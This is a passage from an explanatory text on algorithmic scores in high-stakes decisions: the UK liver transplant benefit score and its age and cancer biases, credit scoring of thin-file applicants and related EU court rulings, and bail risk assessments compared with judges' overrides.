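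The developers chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer ones. In their joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities accept that explanation for the original design but argue that more data now exist. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in early adulthood.

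The cap also undermined the reason for ranking patients by benefit instead of need. Benefit is predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one. If the first figure is nearly the same for everyone, the ranking is much the same as one based on how soon patients would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its advocates had presented the prediction of survival after a transplant as its main advantage.

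There is a good argument for ranking by need. In the invented example, only the younger patient can wait up to three years. If another liver becomes available in the second year, giving the first to the older patient saves both, while giving it to the younger patient saves only one. Comparing the lifetime gains from a single liver doesn't account for the second liver. Livers did shift from younger to older patients after 2018, and death rates evened out across the age range.

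The defence holds only if the younger patient's turn comes and the years of waiting are tolerable. A count of deaths does not include the harm that waiting does to patients who survive. In the charities' response, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years, becoming too ill to work in the second year, and then having to restart a career from nothing.

The other is that the predictions of survival without a transplant are right. The two age groups had the same median severity, yet predicted survival was more than three times as long for the younger patients. Age may well make the same liver disease more dangerous, but the data on this are weak because patients who receive a transplant drop out of the waiting-list records. Nobody observes how long they would have survived without it, and they are often the patients whom doctors considered most urgent. The 2024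 researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predicted benefits inaccurate. They also found that the American and Eurotransplant systems, which use other severity scores, did not give priority by age.

### Patients with cancer

The score also covers patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. For these patients, the waiting-list prediction was implausible even within five years, because their predicted survival without a transplant was longer than that of otherwise identical patients who had no cancer.

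The score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one, so overestimating survival without a transplant lowers the score by the same amount. If a patient would live for 400 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, the score should be 1,200. If the model instead predicts 900 days without a transplant, the score is 700, and the patient may fall hundreds of places on the list. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

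The formulas were ordinary regressions, which anyone with the right training can read. But the developers had used separate sets for patients with and without cancer because the data came from different sources. A single model would have given cancer its own coefficient (the number that sets how much a factor raises or lowers the prediction), and a statistician would have noticed if it lengthened predicted survival. The separate models had no such coefficient. Each could look sensible by itself, since worse blood results shortened predicted survival in both, but the cancer model started from a much higher baseline for survival.

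Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They compare the error with that of an older model, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have taken away the treatment behind their good results.

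To find the fault, researchers had to run a simulated population through both sets of formulas and compare the results for similar patients. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, was among the researchers who described the implausible predictions in a letter to *The Lancet* in March 2023. By then the scheme's own monitoring had detected the effect on cancer patients, and NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the coefficients and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, it also changed the models for patients without cancer. Whether a patient was in hospital had been a statistically significant factor in these models, but the statisticians set its coefficient to zero so that it no longer affected the score.

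Neither change altered the five-year limit. In April 2025, PSC Support and the other charities were still asking whether the 2022 update had worked as intended for people with cancer.

Some clinicians defended the score's treatment of cancer. According to a reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. In a separate letter, Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

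This could justify making many cancer patients wait. Patients with a stable liver can be expected to survive longer, and those whose cancer is likely to return can be expected to benefit less from a transplant. But the calculation already included liver function. The critics had compared patients with the same liver function, and cancer should not make a patient live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it.

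### No override and no appeal

Sarah Meredith was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, when the *Financial Times* reported her case in November 2023. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she discovered by accident that the score existed and would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors did not know even the basics about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She found that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

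She found a web calculator that Harrison's team had built. By entering her own details and changing one of the 28 variables, she could see how strongly the score disadvantaged younger people. She didn't need to understand the variables to do this.

Doctors can refuse a liver on a patient's behalf, and they often do: by September 2025, 69 patients had received 11 or more offers, and one had received 34. But doctors cannot move a patient up the list. Since 2011, the UK has had a National Appeals Panel for patients who do not meet the standard criteria for joining the list. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that it approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received between 2011 and 2020. The panel does not hear appeals about the order of patients on the list, so a listed patient with an equally unusual condition has nobody to ask for a review of their position.

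Centres can make up for this with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which they allocate themselves. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors can give them to people who have waited a long time under the score. Overriding the national ranking would be harder, because another patient would lose the liver, and the doctor arguing for the override usually knows nothing about that patient.

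The *Financial Times* also quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was wrong to say nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received livers by other routes.

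These figures disprove the claim that it was impossible. But they are little help in judging whether younger patients were at a disadvantage, because they leave out how many people of that age were waiting, how ill they were and how long they waited. The share of young recipients who got their livers through the score, about a third, is not suspicious in itself, because offers ranked by the score led to only roughly 36% of all UK liver transplants in the scheme's first ninety months, including those for children and emergencies.

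The reader who described the *Lancet* letters also objected that the old rule was a statistical formula too, and that the critics seemed to dislike the new one only because it had more variables. The reader is right about the old rule. The UK was never choosing between a formula and doctors' unaided judgement, and with so many patients and so little time, it needed some rule. But the complaint about age does not depend on the number of variables, since a formula with three variables and a five-year limit could have the same fault. The extra complexity was a separate problem because doctors could not follow the calculation well enough to notice when its results made no sense.

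### The formal review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and surveyed patients in early 2025. The charity PSC Support invited patients to hear the draft recommendations at two online meetings on 23 September (*NLOS*, 2025). Its reply to the draft six days later, also titled *NLOS*, describes the main recommendations.

The draft proposed a score that ranks patients by need and no longer uses age as an unadjusted variable. Besides the risk of death, need would include clinical factors beyond UKELD and possibly quality of life, although the review acknowledged that there is no validated measure of quality of life for this purpose. In April, the charities had suggested a different solution to the age problem, asking for more weight on years of life gained after the first five. A ranking by need would still not count those later years, but being young would no longer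 lower a patient's place by itself.

Patients with cancer or less common conditions would join the same system as everyone else. Standard "exception points" would raise the priority of people whose diagnoses the basic score handles badly. The draft also recommended starting an appeals process immediately and providing a tool that would let patients and doctors calculate scores themselves.

Some of this will require new software as well as new formulas. The review found that changes the scheme's advisers had agreed were still outstanding after more than five years, and PSC Support wants them finished before or alongside the redesign.

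Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about the cancer predictions, and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting its recommendations into practice. At about the same time, NHS Blood and Transplant reported in a paper that staff were examining what effect the recommendations would have. In July 2026, its public description of the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still named the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for matching livers to patients, so the redesign appears to be unfinished in late 2026. Until a new ranking has proved fair in use, PSC Support wants transplant centres to keep control of the livers they now allocate themselves.

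## Credit scores: people with little data and lenders who rely on the number

A lender finds out whether its prediction about an applicant was right only if it grants the loan. It can count the loans that went bad, but it cannot observe which refused applicants would have repaid, just as nobody can observe how long a liver recipient would have lived without the transplant.

Credit scores also carry less information about some applicants than about others. In the United States, applicants with uninformative records are more likely to be poor or to belong to an ethnic minority.

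### From a credit record to a number

Credit bureaus collect records of people's loans, cards and missed payments, and sell lenders reports and scores based on them. In Germany, firms use the scores to decide whether to lend or let someone buy on account, and on what terms, according to the consumer federation vzbv (2026). Schebitz (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that scores are also used in decisions about mobile phone contracts and flat rentals.

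Most scores restate a probability on a more convenient scale:

score = a + b × ln(odds of repaying)

The bureau chooses a and b. If a score of 600 means that 15 people repay for each one who defaults, and every 40 points doubles those odds, the predicted chance of default is 6.3% at 600, 3.2% at 640 and 1.6% at 680. By the threshold formula given earlier, a lender that earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 10%.

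An older scorecard adds up points for a few facts that its developers picked, such as how long the applicant has had credit and whether any payment was late. Machine-learning models can use hundreds of facts and find combinations that matter. For example, heavy use of a credit card might be a bad sign only in someone who has recently opened several accounts.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared machine-learning models with simpler statistical models on US mortgages. The machine-learning models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to them. They expected approvals to rise in every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

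A more accurate model can raise both a group's approval rate and the average interest rate it pays. Suppose the old scorecard gives 100 applicants a 12% chance of default, so the lender refuses them all. A better model separates them into 60 people at 6% and 40 at 21%, and the 60 now get loans. The old scorecard rates another 100 applicants at 6%, and the new model puts half of them at 3% and half at 9%. All of them still get loans, but those at 9% pay more interest. If an ethnic group is overrepresented among those at 9%, its average interest rate can rise even though more of its members get loans.

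Approvals can also fall, because a better model will move some people from just below the 10% line to just above it. Blattner and Nelson (2021) cite a 2020 version of the same paper as a warning that disadvantaged groups could get fewer loans.

### Thin files

A thin file is a credit record with too little history to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. For example, 1,000 applicants might each have one credit card, opened six months ago and always paid on time. If 80 of them will default, the best possible score for each is an 8% risk of default. The lender can't use that score to identify the 80, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because all 1,000 records are identical.

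In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, predicted default after a mortgage application. They linked credit records from 2009 to 2017 for 50 million Americans to data on those people's homes and backgrounds. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's estimate of income.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

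Blattner and Nelson then tried to close the gap with better models. They trained three kinds of model on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants. Two were machine-learning models that used 219 facts from each record. The new models predicted about as well as the commercial score and had the same weakness. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference to the gap, and neither did giving the smaller groups more weight. The extra weight should have helped if the problem were only that the models were tuned to the majority.

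The records themselves explained much more. The AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts and 0.85 among people with 10 to 14, which means the score ranks the wrong person first in about 28 of every 100 pairs in the first group and 15 in the second. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a past default at least 90 days overdue. Scores also predict less well for people with such a default on file.

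To see how much of the gap came from such differences, the researchers sorted applicants into nine groups by the length of their credit record, their past defaults and whether they had a mortgage. Differences in the mix of these groups accounted for 46–53% of the gap in AUC. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, since an overall AUC is not a simple average of the AUCs of its groups.

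Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, so the scores were less accurate at predicting first defaults for disadvantaged people than for others. Adding records of payday loans did not help. Blattner and Nelson suspect that poorer and minority borrowers have less stable incomes, so more of their defaults result from events that can't be predicted from credit records, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

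As with Robodebt, no algorithm can recover facts that were never in the record, but payslips or rent records might help distinguish between some of the 1,000 people who each have one card.

### How noise turns into refusals

A noisy score isn't necessarily too low. It can still cost good applicants their loans, because a sensible lender puts less trust in it. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the best estimate of an applicant is a weighted average of what the signal suggests, s, and the average for the group, m. With a single signal:

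estimate = (h × s + h₀ × m) / (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the signal, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true risk in the group. The noisier the signal, the closer the estimate stays to the average.

In this example, the average applicant is at 600 and the lender approves anyone at 660 or above. One applicant would be at 720 based on their record alone. If the record gets three times as much weight as the average, the estimate is 690 and the applicant gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other people's, which cuts the record's weight relative to the average to about a fifth. The estimate for the same record is then 646, and the lender refuses the loan.

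Noise can also raise a weak applicant's score. An applicant whose record suggests 480 would score 510 with the precise signal and 554 with the noisy one. If the lender's threshold were 540, that person would get a loan only with the noisy signal. Noise reduces approvals mainly when the threshold is above the group's average.

In a simulation of the US mortgage market, giving everyone equally precise scores shrank the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants came from ending refusals that made no economic sense. The simulation assumes bell-shaped distributions of risk and noise and holds the rest of the market fixed, so the figure is more a guide to the size of the problem than a forecast.

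### Errors that never reach the books

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. Of the 700, 35 default. Of the 300, 60 would have defaulted and 240 would have repaid. The lender learns about the 35 defaults but not that the 240 would have repaid. Those 240 are false positives if a refusal counts as a flag.

Most of those 240 refusals may still have been reasonable. With a threshold of 10%, the lender is right to refuse somebody with a 27.5% chance of default, even though that person will probably repay. But suppose the 300 consist of 200 people at 27.5% and 100 people with thin files whose true risk is 5%. The lender should have accepted those 100 by its own standard, and refusing them lost it money, though its accounts won't show the mistake or the loss.

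The next model will have the same gap in its data, because its developers can train it only on loans that lenders granted. It therefore learns least about the kinds of people whom lenders usually refuse. A person who can't borrow also can't build a record of repaying. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit at one time leads to unequal information later.

Researchers can partly get around this problem. Blattner and Nelson tracked the other debts of refused mortgage applicants, and counted a default if an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months. This works for most applicants, since over 90% had some other loan, but not for those with no credit at all, whose files are the thinnest. It also assumes that people who fall behind on other debts would fall behind on a mortgage. The two are highly correlated among people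 who got a mortgage.

They also used the timing of US bank inspections. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, so some people get mortgages that the same bank would have refused them a few months earlier. Their repayments give some evidence about applicants near the approval threshold. A lender could get this evidence directly by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the extra defaults.

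### The case for scores

Lenders can reasonably argue that a noisy score is better than none. An AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts is well above the 0.5 expected from chance. A lender without the score would know less about these applicants and might refuse everyone it had never dealt with. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research on how scores help lenders judge new borrowers, and the approvals that Fuster and colleagues expected in every group also support the lenders' argument.

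Scores are also consistent, so two people with identical records get the same number on the same day at any branch. Loan officers can discriminate or have conflicts of interest, and many studies have looked for both in lending. Scores also leave a record that outsiders can test. Blattner and Nelson could measure how much worse the score served poorer applicants because each applicant had one. It would be far harder to measure this for loan officers' individual judgments.

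This is a strong argument against going back to unaided judgement. It is a weaker defence of refusing thin-file applicants on the score alone, since neither study compared the score with a loan officer who had also seen an applicant's payslips. The large gains in Blattner and Nelson's simulation come from better information about people, which a lender can seek while still using the score.

### Three weeks of wrong scores

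If a consistently applied calculation is wrong, the mistake affects everyone it applies to. On 17 March 2022, Equifax, one of the main US credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculated scores. The changed code worked out some facts that depend on the date, such as those about late card payments, from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to a consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator (*In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025).

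The scoring formulas were sound, but they were given out-of-date inputs. If the fixed date was a year old, for example, a late payment from two years ago would count as one year old, and an account opened in 2019 would look a year younger than it was.

The fault lasted until 8 April. Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. On the invented scale above, a drop from 640 to 615 raises the predicted chance of default from 3.2% to 4.9%. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms. It also found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system without proper safeguards.

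A lender looking at one application had almost no chance of noticing the error, because a score of 615 is plausible and nothing about the applicant was unusual. Applicants who checked their own records might have found every entry correct. The error was visible only as a shift in many people's scores on the same day, so comparing scores before and after the change would have been a better safeguard than any number of people reviewing single cases.

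In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, partly for how it handled disputes. The company received about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority of them, it asked the lender that had supplied the disputed entry and accepted the lender's answer, a two-digit code, without reviewing it or comparing it with the documents the customer had sent. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

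### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

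Credit bureaus seemed to fall outside this rule, because banks make the decisions. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

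The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Three conditions had to be met. First, there must be a decision, and the Court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody seriously disputed for SCHUFA's scores. Third, it must affect the person significantly, and the Court considered this met because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

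The CJEU was also worried that applicants might not get the explanation they had a right to. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how the score had been produced.

This test does not ask whether the lender is right to rely on the score. A bank that follows an excellent score for good reasons triggers Article 22 as surely as one that follows a poor score out of habit. Much also hangs on the finding that banks refuse in almost all cases, which, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU took from the German court's description. The judgment does not set a minimum degree of reliance, which leaves room for argument about a lender that weighs the score alongside income and savings. (The EU's AI Act separately classes most credit scoring as high-risk.)

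### What the applicant may learn

In a second case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. It refused her even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February judgment, the company must explain which of her data it used and how, in terms she can follow. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sarah Meredith learned roughly this about her liver score by changing one entry at a time in a web calculator. If the company says the material contains trade secrets, it must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.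 National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

German courts have since disagreed about who can claim such an explanation. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had sent OQ's case to Luxembourg, held that SCHUFA's general disclosures were not enough. The Munich appeal court leaned towards a narrower view in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025). It said that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere creation of a score, and that a claimant who wants to stop the scoring must show that a particular firm's decision rested at least decisively on the score.

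On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. According to Schebitz, the company had already given the claimants their stored data, the scores it had sent out over the previous twelve months and the types of data behind those scores. The claimants wanted to know how the scores were calculated. *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the court partly set aside four judgments of the Dresden appeal court and sent the cases back. Under the test described in *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), a fuller explanation is due if a firm relied decisively on the score for its decision.

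That puts applicants at a disadvantage, because only the lender knows how much weight it gave the score. The court made that weight easier for applicants to prove, according to Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, but for now SCHUFA need not disclose anything more. Austria's highest administrative court ruled similarly that the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision, and that the mere possibility of harm is not enough (VwGH, 2026).

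## Bail decisions: the argument for following the formula

European judges have worried that lenders rely on scores too heavily. Psychologists who compared formulas with experts worried instead that experts overrule formulas too often and do worse as a result. Bail is a good test of the psychologists' argument, because many US judges see a score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and are free to ignore it.

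### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person. A clinician weighs the facts by judgement, while a formula gives each one a fixed weight and adds them up. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods with the same information, on questions such as whether a parolee would stay out of prison, and the clinicians did no better than the formulas. In 1966, Jack Sawyer added studies in which the clinicians had information that the formula didn't use, for instance from an interview, and they still did no better.

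Reviews by Dawes, Faust and Meehl in 1989 and by Grove and Meehl in 1996 covered over a hundred comparisons and agreed that formulas almost never did worse than clinicians. Release decisions were a standard example. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the Pennsylvania parole board, which considers prisoners for release after half of their maximum sentence. By 2000, Grove and colleagues had collected 136 studies from many fields. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. Many of the rest were ties rather than wins for the formula.

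Experts can still be useful as observers, even when a formula combines their observations better than they do. In an early study of patients given shock therapy, a formula clearly beat the psychiatric staff, even though some of the "facts" it used were vague impressions of the kind that staff form every day.

Some psychologists objected that we can learn nothing about an individual from averages. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, saw a "fatal non-sequitur" in predicting what one delinquent will do from the fact that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. The delinquent will either reoffend or not, but a parole board has to decide before it knows which. If the board has no information that distinguishes this delinquent from the others, it will be wrong four times in five when it predicts that such people won't reoffend.

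### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of a justified exception. A formula that is usually right about a man predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. An observer who knows this should overrule the formula.

A broken leg is easy to confirm, and it obviously keeps people at home. The formula leaves it out only because it is rare. But people think they have found such an exception too often. They notice that the man looks tired, or that it is raining, and treat this as equally decisive.

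Suppose the formula makes 1,000 predictions that people will go to the cinema, and 100 are wrong. In 20 of those 100 cases, the person has a broken leg. An observer who overrules the formula in only those 20 cases cuts the errors to 80. If the observer also overrules it in 100 other cases because of irrelevant signs, about 8 of those overrides will correct an error by luck and 92 will create one. The total then rises to 164, much worse than the formula's 100, even though the observer spotted every broken leg. Even 24 mistaken exceptions would cancel the benefit of the 20 good ones.

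### Predicting what defendants will do

Soon after an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge may also set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to be released. In many places, the judge's main task is to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to release. Crime by released defendants could fall by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could fall by about 42% with no increase in crime. Results from a national dataset were similar. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges were responding to noise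 as if it were a signal, which is the mistake of treating too many cases as exceptions.

These gains are hard to measure because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as lenders don't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It is risky to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the record doesn't show.

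One of the researchers' solutions was to compare strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. They started with the people the lenient judges had released, so every outcome was known. They then used the algorithm to pick extra people to jail until its release rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the crime rates. This is a fair test of how well the algorithm chooses whom else to jail, but it can't directly test the choice of whom else to release, so the 42% figure depends more on assumptions.

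### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges working without it. Studying judges who have seen a score tests overrides more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 such judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past arrests, and recommends jail for the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of its recommendations to release.

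A strict judge may have fewer released defendants who offend simply because the judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 85% with the lowest scores had gone free instead:

difference = misconduct rate of the people the judge released − misconduct rate of the same share of people, chosen by lowest score

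A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and departs from the recommendations only because of a general preference for leniency, gets a difference of zero.

Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Within a given shift, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges had similar defendants. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates for people below it against the misconduct rates of those released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate misconduct if everyone below the cutoff had gone free. Several judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually didn't have to extend far.

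On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points and held up well in other tests. It was at least 87% when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, and 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. But both estimates depend on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the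 researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The data were too noisy to identify them individually, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The second group is larger than the best 10% and probably includes some judges who were worse than the algorithm. Even so, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the first group's was 3.5 points above. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second, which suggests skill rather than luck.

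Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They also made similar mistakes with facts that the algorithm had already counted. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. A model that imitated how each group used the recorded facts did slightly worse than the algorithm.

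The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts outside the formula. The weaker judges were harsher on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people despite official warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

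The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed. The algorithm rated most of the additional people jailed as low risk, and misconduct among those released hardly fell.

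Better prediction may not explain all of the better judges' success. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision. If these measures helped people stay out of trouble, part of the judges' advantage came from the conditions they set.

Angelova and colleagues measured the combined effect of each judge's decisions, so a judge with a poor result may still have made some correct overrides. The observer in the cinema example did worse than the formula overall but was right about all 20 broken legs. A rule against overrides would have prevented the 92 new errors but also lost those 20 corrections. It is better to allow overrides that rest on a relevant fact missing from the formula. A defendant's threat against a witness may be such a fact, but being on parole is not if the score already includes it. If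 such a fact comes up often and proves predictive, developers can add it to the formula, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

More agreement with the score isn't necessarily an improvement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to release raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who followed official advice may be easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

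### Two randomised trials

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improves a judge's bail decisions. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA. The judge always had a police officer's account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

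Randomisation makes it possible to compare errors despite the unseen outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, N, would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 600 of those N defendants without seeing the score and 620 after seeing it, the number who face cash bail needlessly falls from N − 600 to N − 620, so the score prevents 20 false positives whatever N is.

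*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change significantly. Following the PSA automatically would have produced more false positives than the judges did, and significantly more errors overall in predicting violent crime.

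This result doesn't contradict the findings about the 62 judges. In cases where the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, and the judges imposed it on 25%. A harsher rule will usually produce more false positives even if it ranks people better. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate constant, whereas the Dane County analysis tested the recommendations as they stood. The PSA's lower threshold for cash bail may therefore explain much of its poor result. A county that trusted the ranking could keep it and raise the threshold.

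In a later trial in four Utah counties, judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were often harsher than the PSA risk score recommended. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report that judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail against its advice in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for those who did. Whether the score improved decisions depended on how much harm the researchers assigned to cash bail and to new crimes. The case for showing judges the score was stronger when cash bail was assumed to be more harmful, but under many assumptions the data were inconclusive.

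### When an accurate prediction is not enough

The PSA predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend in neither case, those who would offend only without it, and those who would offend only with it. Two people may each have a 30% risk if released, while cash bail would cut the first person's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 30%. They have the same score, but the judge has a reason to set cash bail only for the first. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that cash bail discourages misconduct.

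Jail prevents most misconduct outside while it lasts, so the objection to jailing people on a prediction has to be moral. Defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent of the charge, and they have not done what the score predicts. Someone may reasonably hold that the state should not lock people up for an offence they might commit, or should do so only to prevent serious violence. A more accurate score would not answer that objection. Even if a judge knew that someone would miss a court date, sending a reminder or arranging transport might be a fairer response than jail.

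The predictions are also far from certain. Figures from the 62-judge study imply that roughly three in ten of the highest-risk defendants whom judges released missed court or were arrested again. The rate might be higher among those the judges jailed. But if it is the same, jailing everyone in that category means jailing about seven people needlessly for every three whose misconduct it prevents. By the threshold formula given earlier, that is worthwhile only if an average case of misconduct does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a needless detention. Many of those cases would be arrests for minor offences, and an arrest does not establish guilt.

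Defenders of scores can fairly reply that judges were jailing people on predictions long before they had a formula. Without the score, judges would still do so, and the evidence from the 62 judges suggests their predictions would be worse. The moral objection therefore applies equally to a judge's prediction and the formula's. It is a reason to jail fewer people, and a good ranking can help a court decide whom to release first.

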